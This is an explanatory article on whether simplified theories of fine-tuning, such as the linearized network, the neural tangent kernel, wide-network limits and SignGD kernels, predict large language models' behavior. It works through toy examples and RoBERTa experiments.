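# How well do simplified theoretical models of fine-tuning predict the behavior of large models?

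## Fine-tuning, simplified models and what counts as a prediction

Fine-tuning means training an already trained neural network further on a smaller, more specific dataset. The first and far larger round of training is called pretraining. During pretraining, a large language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text, and acquires its grammar, its facts and many of its abilities. Fine-tuning then adapts the model to a purpose, such as following instructions or sorting medical records. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a sequence in which developers first fine-tune the model on pairs of instructions and good responses, then adjust it to human preferences.

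No one can calculate exactly how fine-tuning on a given dataset will change a given large model. Theorists therefore study simplified models of fine-tuning that are small or regular enough to solve mathematically. Researchers must test experimentally whether the solutions carry over to networks with billions of weights, and judging the results requires defined terms and a standard for what counts as a successful prediction.

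### How training changes a network

A neural network is a long formula full of adjustable numbers, its weights. NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, defines them as the numerical parameters that help determine a model's output for a given input. The loss is a single number measuring how wrong the outputs are on the training data. The gradient is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. Training moves the weights the opposite way, again and again:

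$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $L$ for the loss, $\nabla L$ for its gradient and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the step size.

Suppose a network has a single weight $w$ and outputs $w$ for the input 1, and the correct output is 3. With squared error, the loss is $(w-3)^2$ and the gradient is $2(w-3)$. If $w$ starts at 2, the gradient is −2. One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 moves $w$ to 2.2, and the loss falls from 1 to 0.64.

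Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) applies this rule using a gradient estimate from a small random batch of examples at each step. Adam, the common choice for language models, keeps running averages of each gradient entry and of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second, so that each weight gets its own step size. SignGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry and moves every weight by the same amount. If Adam used only the current gradient instead of running averages, it would divide each entry by its own size, leaving plus or minus one, which is why theorists often use SignGD in place of Adam. Given two gradient entries of 10 and 0.001, SGD moves the first weight ten thousand times as far as the second, while SignGD moves both equally. This difference alone can make a result that holds for SGD fail in practice.

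In full fine-tuning every weight may change. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. In the notation of *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026), a weight matrix $W_0$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns becomes

$$W = W_0 + \tilde{\alpha} BA$$

where $B$ has $m$ rows and only $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $n$ columns, and $\tilde{\alpha}$ is a fixed scaling factor. The number $r$ is the rank, and it limits how complex the change to the weights can be. By default $B$ starts at zero and $A$ at random values, so the product is zero and training begins exactly at the pretrained model. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers and LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 65,536. On GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, the inventors of LoRA cut the count of trainable weights by a factor of 10,000,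 as *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) recounts. (How large the learning rate for $A$ and $B$ should be is a problem of its own, with its own theory.)

### What theorists strip away

The one-weight network has an exact solution. After $t$ steps the weight is $3 - (1-2\eta)^t$, which is $3 - 0.8^t$ for a learning rate of 0.1. We can use this formula to calculate the weight after a thousand steps without running the training, and to tell in advance that the weight will diverge for any learning rate above 1.

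If the output is instead the product of two weights, $a$ times $b$, the step for each weight depends on the other, and the simple formula no longer applies. LoRA has the same product structure, so it makes even a simple linear problem nonlinear. A real network combines billions of such dependencies with nonlinear functions, and no known closed formula gives the path its weights take.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, point out that researchers can write down the training rule and record every weight and gradient during training, access that few sciences have. But practical systems are so complex that they call a theory tracking the individual parameters of one "all but hopeless". Theorists therefore simplify the problem until they can solve the mathematics, and what they leave out differs from one family of models to the next.

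A *linearized network* replaces the real one with its first-order Taylor expansion at the pretrained weights, so its outputs change linearly with the weights. The neural tangent kernel (NTK), a fixed similarity score between inputs, then governs training. This simplification leaves out feature learning, which is any substantial change in the network's internal representations of its inputs.

The *wide-network limit* lets the number of neurons in each layer grow to infinity, so that theorists can describe the neurons as a population instead of one by one. It ignores the effects of finite size. Depending on how fast the initial weights shrink as the network widens, the limit either keeps feature learning or reduces to the linearized network.

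A *linear network* has several layers but none of the nonlinear functions that normally sit between them. It can compute only linear functions of its input, so it lacks most of what makes neural networks useful. Its training is still nonlinear, because the layers' weights are multiplied together, as $a$ and $b$ are above.

A *one-layer transformer* keeps attention, which a language model uses to combine information from different tokens, but has only one layer of it. It leaves out everything that later layers build from the results of earlier ones.

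A *toy network* is a small network, or an ordinary one trained on an artificial task, designed to show one phenomenon in isolation. Researchers often train it and observe its behavior instead of solving it mathematically. It lacks the size of real models and the messiness of real data.

Toy models usually predict poorly and seem to serve other purposes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science*. The entry gives more reason for hope about idealizations that scientists can undo by degrees, such as by adding a little friction back to a model of a frictionless ice rink. Infinite width is an idealization of this kind, at least in principle, because one can train networks of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 neurons per layer and see whether their behavior approaches that of the infinite case. It might not, just as some physical systems behave differently at a limit than they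 do on the way there. Many theorists believe that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones. Simon's group, who call this the Discretization Hypothesis, grant that no one has yet stated it precisely or proved it.

### Strength, timing and reach

Machine-learning researchers call any output of a model a prediction, but judging a theory requires a narrower sense of the word. Successful predictions in that sense differ greatly in value, depending on how much the theory specified, when the prediction was made, and how large the tested models were.

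*Strength* is the first of these. The weakest useful prediction gives only the direction of an effect, such as that error falls with more training examples. A stronger one gives a scaling exponent. If error falls as the number of examples to the power −1/2, for example, then four times the data halves the error. The strongest gives an actual value, such as an error of 4% at 10,000 examples. Getting the direction right is weak evidence for a theory, because a random guess would be right half the time and quite different theories often predict the same direction. The philosopher Karl Popper held that confirmations should count only when they come from risky predictions, ones that we would have expected to fail had we not known the theory. Simon and colleagues similarly call for deep learning theory to make quantitative statements that a simple, repeatable measurement could refute. Exponents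 are a reasonable middle ground, because a simplified model may get the exponent right even if it gets every constant wrong.

Timing is more contentious. *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* (Pizzochero and Ratti, 2026) starts from the philosopher Roger White's distinction between accommodation and prediction. A theory that entails a fact accommodates it if someone constructed the theory to do so, and predicts it otherwise. The paper's example is general relativity, which Einstein had not tuned to reproduce the bending of starlight by the sun. If he had, the later observations would have been weaker evidence for the theory.

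It is harder than it looks to explain why a theory should get less credit for fitting known results than for predicting new ones. John Stuart Mill thought successful predictions impressed only the ignorant. John Maynard Keynes called their special virtue "altogether imaginary" because he thought a hypothesis gains support from independent reasons to believe it, whether or not it came before the evidence. A thought experiment by Patrick Maher, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018), suggests otherwise. One person watches 99 coin flips, recites the results and adds that the hundredth will be heads. Another writes down all 100 results beforehand and gets the first 99 right. Both now hold the same theory on the same evidence, yet nearly anyone would rather bet on the second person's prediction for the hundredth flip, because that person seems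 to have a method.

The date of a prediction is good evidence of how a theory was built, even though Keynes may well be right that the date has no force of its own. This evidence is very useful in the theory of fine-tuning, where a theorist chooses the architecture, the data distribution, the loss, the limit and the quantity to compute. Someone who already knows the experimental result can, without any dishonesty, keep changing these choices until the mathematics matches it. This can't happen with an *advance prediction*, a claim derived from a simplified model before anyone made the matching observation on a large one. An after-the-fact explanation may be just as true, but it has passed an easier test. Some cases fall in between. Astronomers knew about the odd orbit of Mercury long before relativity, but on one common reading Einstein did not use it to build the theory. A derivation that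 comes after an experiment but has no part fitted to it deserves similar intermediate credit, though outsiders can check dates more easily than what a theorist had in mind.

*Reach* describes whether a prediction was tested only in the toy setting, on models of around a hundred million weights, or on models with billions. Results can change with model size, and not necessarily in proportion to it. Engineers who tow a 1:100 model of a ship through water cannot multiply its resistance by a hundred to get the ship's resistance, because the relation between the two is nonlinear and has to be studied separately.

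The record for neural networks is mixed, and the best recent evidence comes from pretraining. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested design choices at larger scale after they had done well on synthetic tasks in models below 100 million weights. One was the Canon layer, a small component that mixes information between neighboring tokens. The earlier conclusions largely held in models of up to 8 billion weights, trained on up to a trillion tokens. Such extrapolation could work better or worse for fine-tuning, and success in pretraining does not show which.

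A theory that seems to fail at small scale may have been tested on badly tuned networks. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's loss to its size and its amount of data. Other researchers had found these laws unreliable in small models. Lourie's team could not recover a usable law either when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings per model size, but they found a rough one with 64 and an accurate one with 256. Small models are harder to tune. The share of settings that came within 0.1 bits per character of the best result rose from 7.9% at 4 million weights to 28.1% at 134 million.

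Careless experiments can also produce false successes. Early comparisons found that small add-ons such as LoRA performed as well as full fine-tuning, but many of them used the same data to choose the best checkpoint and to report its score. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* reports that, with separate data for each step and 10 to 20 repetitions, LoRA trailed full fine-tuning by 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points on tasks with more than 1,000 training examples.

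### What a correct prediction leaves open

Suppose that a monthly pass is enough to get a person onto the bus. If Anna is on the bus, we can't conclude that she has a pass, since she may have paid in coins. Nor can we conclude that Ben is walking just because he has no pass. In the vocabulary of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions*, the pass is a sufficient condition for riding but not a necessary one. Paying a fare in some form is necessary to ride legitimately.

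When a simplified model's prediction comes true in a large model, the simplified model's assumptions may hold there, or the same behavior may have another cause. LoRA is an example. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) traces the method to the hypothesis that the weight changes in fine-tuning have low rank. If so, a low-rank addition should do about as well as full fine-tuning, and on GPT-3 it did, at ranks from 1 to 8. But when other researchers measured the weight changes that full fine-tuning makes in Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, they needed 10 to 100 times the rank of a typical LoRA addition to account for 90% of the variance. The two experiments used different models, so the second does not flatly refute the hypothesis. It does show that the GPT-3 result was weak evidence for it, because a low-rank change can be good enough for a task even where full fine-tuning makes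 a high-rank one.

Ben's case matches a common misreading of theorems. Gan and colleagues cite a proof that LoRA can make a network reproduce any smaller target network if the rank is at least the network's width times the target's depth, divided by the network's depth. For a network 4,096 units wide and 32 layers deep, and a target of 4 layers, that is rank 512. Practitioners routinely use rank 8 or 16. The theorem doesn't establish whether those ranks will fail, because it proves only that rank 512 is enough, and a lower rank might also be enough.

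Theorems of the opposite kind give necessary conditions. The same survey cites one on prompt tuning, a method that leaves the network's weights unchanged and trains a string of artificial tokens placed before the input. The amount of information that a transformer can memorize this way is at most proportional to the length of the string, so memorizing a given amount is impossible if the string is too short.

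A failed prediction is, in one respect, more informative than a successful one. If the mathematics is sound and the experiment was careful, a wrong prediction means that at least one assumption does not hold in the large model. But a typical derivation makes several assumptions at once, such as a tiny learning rate, SGD in place of Adam, very wide layers and squared error, and the failure alone does not show which of them fail. Finding out takes further experiments that bring the real training run closer to the theory one assumption at a time, for instance by replacing Adam with SGD and leaving everything else the same.

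## The linearized model, its kernel and its error

Fine-tuning usually leaves a model's weights close to their pretrained values, and any smooth function is nearly linear over a short enough distance. The linearized network therefore treats the model's output as a linear function of its weights, which lets theorists solve it completely. Its predictions carry over to the real network only if this approximation stays accurate throughout training, and theorists have proved that it does under three conditions.

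### From a Taylor expansion to kernel regression

Write $f(x;\theta)$ for the output of a network with weights $\theta$ on an input $x$. To keep the notation simple, let the output be a single number, such as a score for how positive a film review is. The first-order Taylor expansion at the pretrained weights $\theta_0$ is

$$\bar f(x;\theta) = f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0)$$

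The gradient here is of the output, not the loss. Because we evaluate it only at $\theta_0$, it stays the same throughout training and serves as a fixed feature vector, a list of numbers that describes $x$. For RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million weights, each sentence becomes a list of 125 million numbers. The linearized network is linear in the weights, but it depends on $x$ in as complicated a way as the original network does.

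Now take one step of SGD on a single training example $x'$. Let $\chi$ be the output derivative, the rate at which the loss rises with the output. For squared error it is twice the output minus the target. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is $\chi$ times the gradient of the output, so the step changes the weights by $-\eta\chi\nabla f(x';\theta_0)$. Putting this into the expansion gives the change in the output for any other input $x$:

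$$\Delta \bar f(x) = -\eta\,\chi\,K(x,x'), \qquad K(x,x') = \nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\nabla f(x';\theta_0)$$

$K$ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), called empirical here because its gradients come from an actual finite network. If the outputs for two inputs depend on the weights in much the same way, $K$ is large and positive, and a step that raises one output also raises the other. If their gradients are perpendicular, $K$ is zero, and training on one input doesn't change the output for the other.

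With $n$ training examples, the kernel values form an $n$ by $n$ matrix $K$. Let $u(t)$ be the list of outputs on those examples and $y$ the list of targets, and let time $t$ be the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. For squared error and very small steps,

$$\frac{du}{dt} = -2K(u-y), \qquad u(t)-y = e^{-2Kt}\,(u(0)-y)$$

The weights no longer appear in the problem. The part of the error that lies along an eigenvector of $K$ with eigenvalue $\mu$ shrinks as $e^{-2\mu t}$, independently of the other parts. At time 0.5, the part with eigenvalue 10 has practically vanished, while the part with eigenvalue 0.1 is still about 90% of its original size.

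If $K$ is invertible, training ends at

$$\bar f(x) = f(x;\theta_0) + k(x)^\top K^{-1}\,(y-u(0))$$

where $k(x)$ lists the similarities between $x$ and each training example. Statisticians know this formula as kernel regression. It corrects the pretrained model's output on a new input by a weighted sum of that input's similarities to the training data.

The problem is convex, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. The problem can also be small. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2023) includes a task in which the model sorts questions into six types after seeing 16 examples of each. Treating each of the six scores as a separate output gives a 576 by 576 matrix in place of 125 million weights.

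In practice one often adds a small number $\sigma$ to the diagonal of $K$ before inverting it, so that the solution does not chase every noisy label. According to Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, a larger $\sigma$ acts roughly like stopping training earlier. They also prove bounds on the training error that remains:

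$$\left(\frac{\sigma\|y\|}{\sigma+\mu_{\max}}\right)^2 \le \text{error} \le \left(\frac{\sigma\|y\|}{\sigma+\mu_{\min}}\right)^2$$

The smallest eigenvalue is nearly always close to zero in the experiments, which makes the upper bound almost useless. For one measured kernel, the lower and upper bounds are about 0.1% and 96% of the error of a model that always outputs zero.

### A network with two weights

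All of this is exact for the linearized network. Malladi et al. require two properties for a real network to follow it. Each step must change the output by about as much as the current gradient predicts (linearization), and that gradient must stay about what it was before fine-tuning (fixed features). A tiny learning rate is enough for the first property but not the second, because many tiny steps can together move the parameters far enough to change the gradient.

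Consider a network with two weights, $f = abx$, with $a=b=1$ after pretraining. It outputs 1 on the input $x=1$, and we fine-tune it to output a target $y$ instead. The gradient of the output is $(b, a)$, so the kernel is $a^2+b^2$, which starts at 2. The two weights receive equal steps, so they stay equal, and training ends when both reach $\sqrt{y}$.

Post-hoc linearization is a test that puts the weight change found by ordinary training into the linearized model. Here it gives an output of $1 + 2(\sqrt{y}-1)$, and we can check how much of the change from 1 to $y$ the linearized model reproduces.

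| Target | Final $a$ and $b$ | Linearized output | Share of change recovered | Kernel (from 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.095 | 1.191 | 95% | 2.4 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 67% | 8 |
| 9 | 3 | 5 | 50% | 18 |

The kernel grows in proportion to the target, while the share of the improvement that the linearized model recovers falls much more slowly. The two-weight network can therefore pass a loose accuracy test even after its kernel has grown fourfold. Malladi and colleagues count linearization as present if the linearized model recovers at least half of that improvement, and the network meets this standard for every target up to 9. They also measure the kernel, but in this example it could nearly triple and still meet their cutoff.

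When trained from scratch with a target of 4, the linearized model outputs exactly 4, but its weights end at $a=b=2.5$ instead of the real network's 2. It also learns at the wrong speed. Its error shrinks at a constant rate of 4 per unit of time, twice the initial kernel, while the real network's rate climbs from 4 to 16.

### Very wide networks

Jacot and colleagues introduced the NTK in 2018 to describe infinitely wide networks. If such a network starts from suitably scaled random weights, its kernel stays constant during gradient descent.

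We can see why by taking $n$ copies of the two-weight network, each with its own random $a_i$ and $b_i$, summing their outputs and dividing by $\sqrt{n}$. The kernel $K$ is now the average of $a_i^2+b_i^2$. For very small steps, $K^2 - 4f^2/n$ stays constant throughout training. Suppose the kernel starts at 2 and training raises the output $f$ from 1 to 4. With a single pair of weights the kernel reaches 8, as before. With 100 pairs it reaches 2.14, and with 10,000 pairs only 2.0015, because each weight has to contribute so little to the change in output.

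This depends on the scaling. If we divide by $n$ instead of $\sqrt{n}$, raise the learning rate by a factor of $n$ to compensate and start every weight at 1, the kernel grows from 2 to 8 regardless of the number of pairs. *Tensor Programs IVb* (Yang and Littwin, 2023) credits Yang and Hu with proving that, as the width grows, a plain layered network trained with SGD for a fixed time either has a fixed kernel or learns features. Predictors based on the infinite-width NTK often do worse than finite networks. The usual explanation is that they learn no features, though *Infinite Width Models That Work* (2024) disputes how much this matters.

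Fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights, not random ones. Sun and Raskutti (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization*, extend the infinite-width argument to a pretrained transformer and prove that the error of the linearized model shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the width. They assume that pretraining began from random Gaussian weights and that the fine-tuning learning rate is inversely proportional to the width. This scaling of weights and learning rate normally keeps pretraining in the linear regime too, so the result probably doesn't cover models that learned features during pretraining, as large models do.

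### Tasks the model can nearly do already

Malladi's group found a condition that allows for feature learning in pretraining. Suppose we want a model to judge film reviews. We could attach a new, untrained output layer, or we could add "It was" and a blank to the end of each review and compare the scores the model gives to "great" and "terrible" as the missing word. RoBERTa was pretrained to fill in blanks, so a good enough model of this kind should do well on the second version before any fine-tuning.

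They call a task *natural* if the output derivative $\chi$ goes to zero on every example as the pretrained network becomes infinitely wide. Their theorem states that fine-tuning on a natural task exhibits both linearization and fixed features in that limit, provided the outputs neither explode nor freeze as the width grows.

One step of the two-weight network shows the mechanism. The new output is

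$$a'b' = ab - \eta\chi(a^2+b^2) + \eta^2\chi^2 ab$$

The linearized model omits only the last term. If $\chi$ is 100 times smaller, the linear change is 100 times smaller and the omitted term is 10,000 times smaller. The rest of the proof shows that $\chi$ stays small. Each step changes the outputs by an amount proportional to $\chi$, and the curvature of the loss is bounded, so $\chi$ cannot grow much over a fixed number of steps. A small $\chi$ has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by a factor that shrinks with width, which is enough to bring even a feature-learning network into the linear regime.

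The theorem predicts that fine-tuning with a well-chosen prompt should be close to linear. Fine-tuning with a new random output layer should be less linear, because a random layer contains no information about the task and $\chi$ starts out large at any width. A badly worded prompt should also make fine-tuning less linear.

No experiment can check the condition directly, since it concerns infinitely wide networks. Malladi and colleagues therefore compared the average output derivative in RoBERTa-base (768 units wide) and RoBERTa-large (1,024 units wide). The derivative was lower in the larger model on four of nine tasks, the same on two and higher on three. The largest fall was from 0.32 to 0.25, on film reviews. The comparison is imperfect because the larger model is also deeper, but it offers little support for the idea that the derivative approaches zero as width grows. Under cross-entropy,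 the usual loss for classification, a model that guesses between two answers would produce a value of 0.5. Several of the measured values were close to this, so it is hard to call those tasks nearly solved.

### A penalty for leaving the pretrained weights

Another way to stay near the pretrained weights is to enforce it. Rahimi Afzal's group add a penalty to the squared error:

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \big(f(x_i;\theta)-y_i\big)^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta_0\|^2$$

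The pull toward $\theta_0$ strengthens as the weights move away, until it balances the push from the data. Let $E_0$ be the size of the pretrained model's error on the training set, and let $L_f$ be the most that the outputs can change per unit of movement in the weights. For a constant $\lambda$, they prove that

$$\|\theta_t-\theta_0\| \le 2L_f E_0\,\frac{1-e^{-\lambda t}}{\lambda}$$

Without a penalty, the last factor becomes $t$ and the bound grows forever. With $\lambda=5$ the factor never exceeds 0.2.

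The theorem that matters more bounds the gap between the fine-tuned network and its linearized counterpart. Let $L_{\nabla}$ be the most that the gradient of the outputs can change per unit of movement, which is zero for a network that is linear in its weights. Then

$$\|f_t-\bar f_t\| \le b\left(t-\frac{1-e^{-\lambda t}}{\lambda}\right), \qquad b = 2L_f^2E_0\left(\frac{4}{\lambda}L_{\nabla}E_0+1\right)$$

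This bound is very loose. For the two-weight network with a target of 1.2 and $\lambda=1$, both models have settled by time 10, the real one at 1.164 and the linearized one at 1.2. The gap is 0.036, but the bound is about 15. A much cruder argument shows that the two outputs can never be more than 0.4 apart, because neither model's error ever exceeds its starting value of 0.2.

The bound is loose for two reasons. First, the proof discards the term that draws the two models' outputs together, so the bound keeps growing in proportion to time even after training has effectively finished. Second, the bound makes an odd comparison between a real network trained with the penalty and a linearized model trained without it. The two would drift apart even if the real network were perfectly linear, so the bound does not vanish when $L_{\nabla}$ is zero. A larger $\lambda$ can't remove this part of the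 bound, and it can also make it harder for the network to learn the task.

The bound on the gap also assumes a constant penalty, while the training rule in the experiments switches the penalty off whenever moving further from $\theta_0$ still reduces the error. In the two-weight example, the penalty would never switch on. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues stress that their analysis covers only fine-tuning with an explicit penalty. They believe that ordinary fine-tuning may implicitly pull the weights toward $\theta_0$ in a similar way, but they have not proved it.

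### Why Adam needs another kernel

So far the kernel has come from SGD, but most people fine-tune language models with Adam. Early in training and at a small learning rate, Adam behaves much like SignGD, which moves every weight by the same amount. Repeating the derivation with a SignGD step gives

$$\Delta \bar f(x) = -\eta\,\text{sign}(\chi)\;\nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\text{sign}\big(\nabla f(x';\theta_0)\big)$$

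The SignGD kernel of Malladi's group is the dot product of the output's gradient on one input with the signs of its gradient on another. Unlike the NTK, it is not symmetric. For example, suppose the gradient is (10, 0.001) on the first input and (−1, 1000) on the second. The NTK between them is −9, so under SGD a step that raises either output lowers the other. Under SignGD with step size $\eta$, a step that raises the first output also raises the second, by $999\eta$, but a step that raises the second lowers the first by about $10\eta$.

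Standard kernel regression requires a symmetric kernel, so Malladi's group also tried a version that takes the signs of both gradients. This version is easier to fit but does not follow from the derivation.

The formula also includes only the sign of the error, not its size. SignGD therefore doesn't slow down as it approaches a target the way SGD does, so the exponential decay and the separate learning speeds no longer apply, even if the features are perfectly fixed. A small $\chi$ also doesn't make SignGD take smaller steps, so for this optimizer the theorem on natural tasks has to assume that the fine-tuning learning rate shrinks along with $\chi$.

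The derivation also assumes one training example per step. If a batch contains two examples that push the same weight in opposite directions, with strengths 0.6 and −0.5, the sum is positive and SignGD takes the same step it would take without the second example. If the second strength is −0.7 instead, the sum is negative and SignGD takes the step it would take with the second example alone. Adding up fixed similarities between pairs of examples cannot reproduce this behavior. Later in training, Adam's running averages add to the problem because each step also depends on earlier gradients.

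*Adaptive Optimization in the ∞-Width Limit* (Littwin and Yang, 2023) analyzes how adaptive optimizers such as Adam behave in infinitely wide networks. Malladi's group summarizes the result as showing that, when batches are large, no kernel can describe general Adam training, such as its late stages. This is true of kernels in the ordinary sense, but Adam does not always cause feature learning. In the longer version of the work, Yang and Littwin show that Adam has the same two kinds of limit as SGD, one with feature learning and one without, "albeit with a *nonlinear* notion of 'kernel.'" In the limit without feature learning, an equation for the outputs alone still describes training, but it is nonlinear, and the closed-form solution of kernel regression does not apply.

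## Does real fine-tuning stay in the linear regime?

Fine-tuning often stays close to the linear regime when a model learns a well-phrased task from a few dozen examples, but it often leaves that regime under other conditions. Most of the direct evidence comes from RoBERTa-base, which has 125 million weights. Researchers later measured kernels in models with 8 billion weights and found that the kernels keep much the same shape during training, which is a weaker property than linearity.

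### The first tests

Early support came from image recognition. *More Than a Toy* (Wei, Hu and Steinhardt, 2022) used random-matrix theory and the empirical NTKs of pretrained vision models to predict how well such models generalize. Malladi and colleagues report that kernel regression with these NTKs came within 6 percentage points of the accuracy of actual fine-tuning on several tasks. Linear fine-tuning would produce matching accuracy, but nonlinear fine-tuning could too, because the gradients of a pretrained network can be good features for a task even if training then changes them.

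When Malladi and colleagues studied language tasks, they therefore tested the training process as well. For each of 14 classification tasks, they drew five random training sets with 16 examples per class and five with 64. They counted a task as solved by the kernel if kernel regression reached at least 90% of the fine-tuned model's score. They also applied post-hoc linearization and required the linearized model to recover at least half of the improvement from fine-tuning. Finally, they computed the kernel before and after fine-tuning and required the average relative change in its entries to stay below 2.0.

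They set these thresholds by hand and urged readers to look at the underlying numbers. By their count, the kernel consistently solved 12 of the 14 tasks, and 8 of those 12 also showed kernel behavior, meaning they passed the other two tests. The average scores suggest a slightly lower count, because three tasks fall short of the 90% mark under SGD at both training-set sizes.

The table gives the scores for five of the tasks, including those three (MNLI, SNLI and TREC). Each cell shows the fine-tuned model's score first and kernel regression's second. The last column comes from a smaller set of runs with 512 examples per class.

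| Task | 16 per class | 64 per class | 512 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 89.0 / 88.3 | 89.7 / 89.2 | 92.0 / 91.0 |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 73.9 / 73.4 | 82.8 / 79.2 | 89.2 / 80.7 |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 59.2 / 53.0 | 68.7 / 60.4 | 78.4 / 67.4 |
| SNLI (the same question, other sentences) | 65.7 / 57.8 | 77.3 / 65.5 | 83.9 / 74.6 |
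| TREC (what type of question is this?) | 80.3 / 56.0 | 93.2 / 77.8 | 97.2 / 88.2 |

On SST-2, the kernel does nearly as well as fine-tuning at every training set size. It trails by 24 points on TREC with 16 examples per class, and by 12 points on SNLI with 64. Across the 13 tasks other than TREC, the average gap grows with more data, from 2.3 points at 16 examples per class to 3.1 at 64 and 4.1 at 512. TREC's gap narrows with more data, so the average over all 14 tasks grows less, from 3.9 to 4.0 to 4.4 points.

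The tasks differ more under post-hoc linearization. The pretrained model scores 79.0% on SST-2, and fine-tuning with Adam on 64 examples per class raises this to 89.3%. The linearized model with the same weight change scores 88.6%, achieving 93% of the improvement. On SNLI, fine-tuning raises accuracy from 49.8% to 76.9%, but the linearized model reaches only 56.9%, or 26% of the improvement. With 16 examples per class, the linearized model scores 47.2% on SNLI, slightly worse than the pretrained model, although this figure varies a lot between training sets.

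The limit on kernel change is too loose to be very useful, as the two-weight network suggested. With Adam and 64 examples per class, the SignGD kernel changed by 0.34 on SST-2 and 0.62 on SNLI. Both changes are well within the limit, but fine-tuning is nearly linear on only one of the two tasks.

Under SGD, the kernel changed more with 64 examples per class than with 16 on six of the eight single-sentence tasks. We can't tell whether the extra data or the extra training steps caused this, because Malladi and colleagues made the number of steps proportional to the number of examples. At 32 steps per training example and 2 to 8 examples per step, a full run went through the small training set between 64 and 256 times.

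The experiments also tested whether SignGD is a fair substitute for Adam. Fine-tuning with SignGD worked about as well as with Adam, and sometimes better. On MNLI with 16 examples per class, SignGD scored 62.1%, against 56.8% for Adam. The substitution therefore seems reasonable for runs like these. The asymmetric kernel that the theory gives for SignGD performed about as well on most tasks as a symmetric version that does not follow from the theory. On TREC, however, the asymmetric kernel scored only 22.7%, against 58.1% for the symmetric one. Malladi's group suspect that the gap comes from the unusual method needed to solve regression with an asymmetric kernel.

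### What the prompt changes

The theory of natural tasks predicts that fine-tuning should be closer to linear with a sensible prompt than with a new output layer. The difference is clear on a dataset of customer reviews. With 64 examples per class and the "It was" prompt, fine-tuning reached 94.3% and the kernel 93.7%. With a new output layer and no prompt, fine-tuning reached 92.7%, but the kernel fell to 82.6%, even though Malladi and colleagues had trained the new layer alone before training the rest of the network.

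They also tried prompts with a blank but no added words. On SST-2 with 16 examples per class, fine-tuning's accuracy fell only from 89.0% to 88.1%, while the kernel's fell from 88.3% to 78.3%. Fine-tuning can evidently make up for a poor prompt by changing the network's features, which a fixed kernel cannot do.

These results support the theory, but they confirm only the direction of an effect. Malladi's group say that they used insights into the importance of prompting to build the theorem, so their prediction was partly an after-the-fact explanation.

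Malladi and colleagues' explanation for the failures is weaker. Five tasks consistently showed no kernel behavior: TREC, MNLI, SNLI, QNLI (does a passage answer a question?) and MPQA (is an opinion positive?). They blame the prompts. The TREC prompt is only a blank and a colon before the question, and the model must fill the blank with a word such as "Entity" or "Human". In MNLI and SNLI, putting the word "Maybe" between two sentences makes the text ungrammatical. MPQA examples are often only one or two words long, so "It was great" doesn't follow them naturally.

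All of this is plausible, but they compared alternative prompts on only six tasks, and only one of those, QNLI, was among the five failures. On QNLI, a prompt found by automatic search lowered the scores of both fine-tuning and the kernel and left the gap between them at 2 points. A better test would be to rewrite the TREC prompt and see whether the gap on TREC closes.

The entailment tasks, which ask whether one sentence follows from another, fit the theory badly. If fine-tuning is linear when the model can nearly do the task already, the kernel should do best where the pretrained model does well. Before any fine-tuning, RoBERTa scores 48.1% on MNLI and 49.8% on SNLI, where guessing among three answers would give about 33%. It scores 51.2% on QNLI and 53.1% on RTE, where guessing between two answers would give 50%. Yet the kernel does poorly on MNLI and SNLI and often matches fine-tuning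 on QNLI and RTE. Malladi and colleagues call this a "deeper mystery" and leave it unexplained. Better-than-chance accuracy may be a poor sign that a task is natural in their sense, since that condition applies to every example.

Fine-tuning with Adam on AG News, a task of sorting articles by topic, leaves the linear regime for a different reason, even though the kernel consistently solves the task. Malladi and colleagues suggest that a very small learning rate would be enough to solve the task and would keep training linear. Their search selected a larger learning rate because it gave the best accuracy. With 64 examples per class, Adam reached 86.8%, only slightly above the 86.2% of its asymmetric kernel. If they are right, linearity depends partly on how the model is trained, as well as on the model and the task.

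### Pulling LoRA toward linearity

LoRA trains far fewer parameters than full fine-tuning, but this does not in itself make training more linear. LoRA starts with one random matrix and one zero matrix, so its initial gradient is a random projection of the full gradient. Random projections to enough dimensions roughly preserve inner products. Malladi et al. use this to prove that LoRA with a large enough rank has nearly the same kernel as full fine-tuning, and that it shows kernel behavior under SGD if full fine-tuning does. The theorem therefore doesn't establish kernel behavior for LoRA on tasks like SNLI, where full fine-tuning is not linear.

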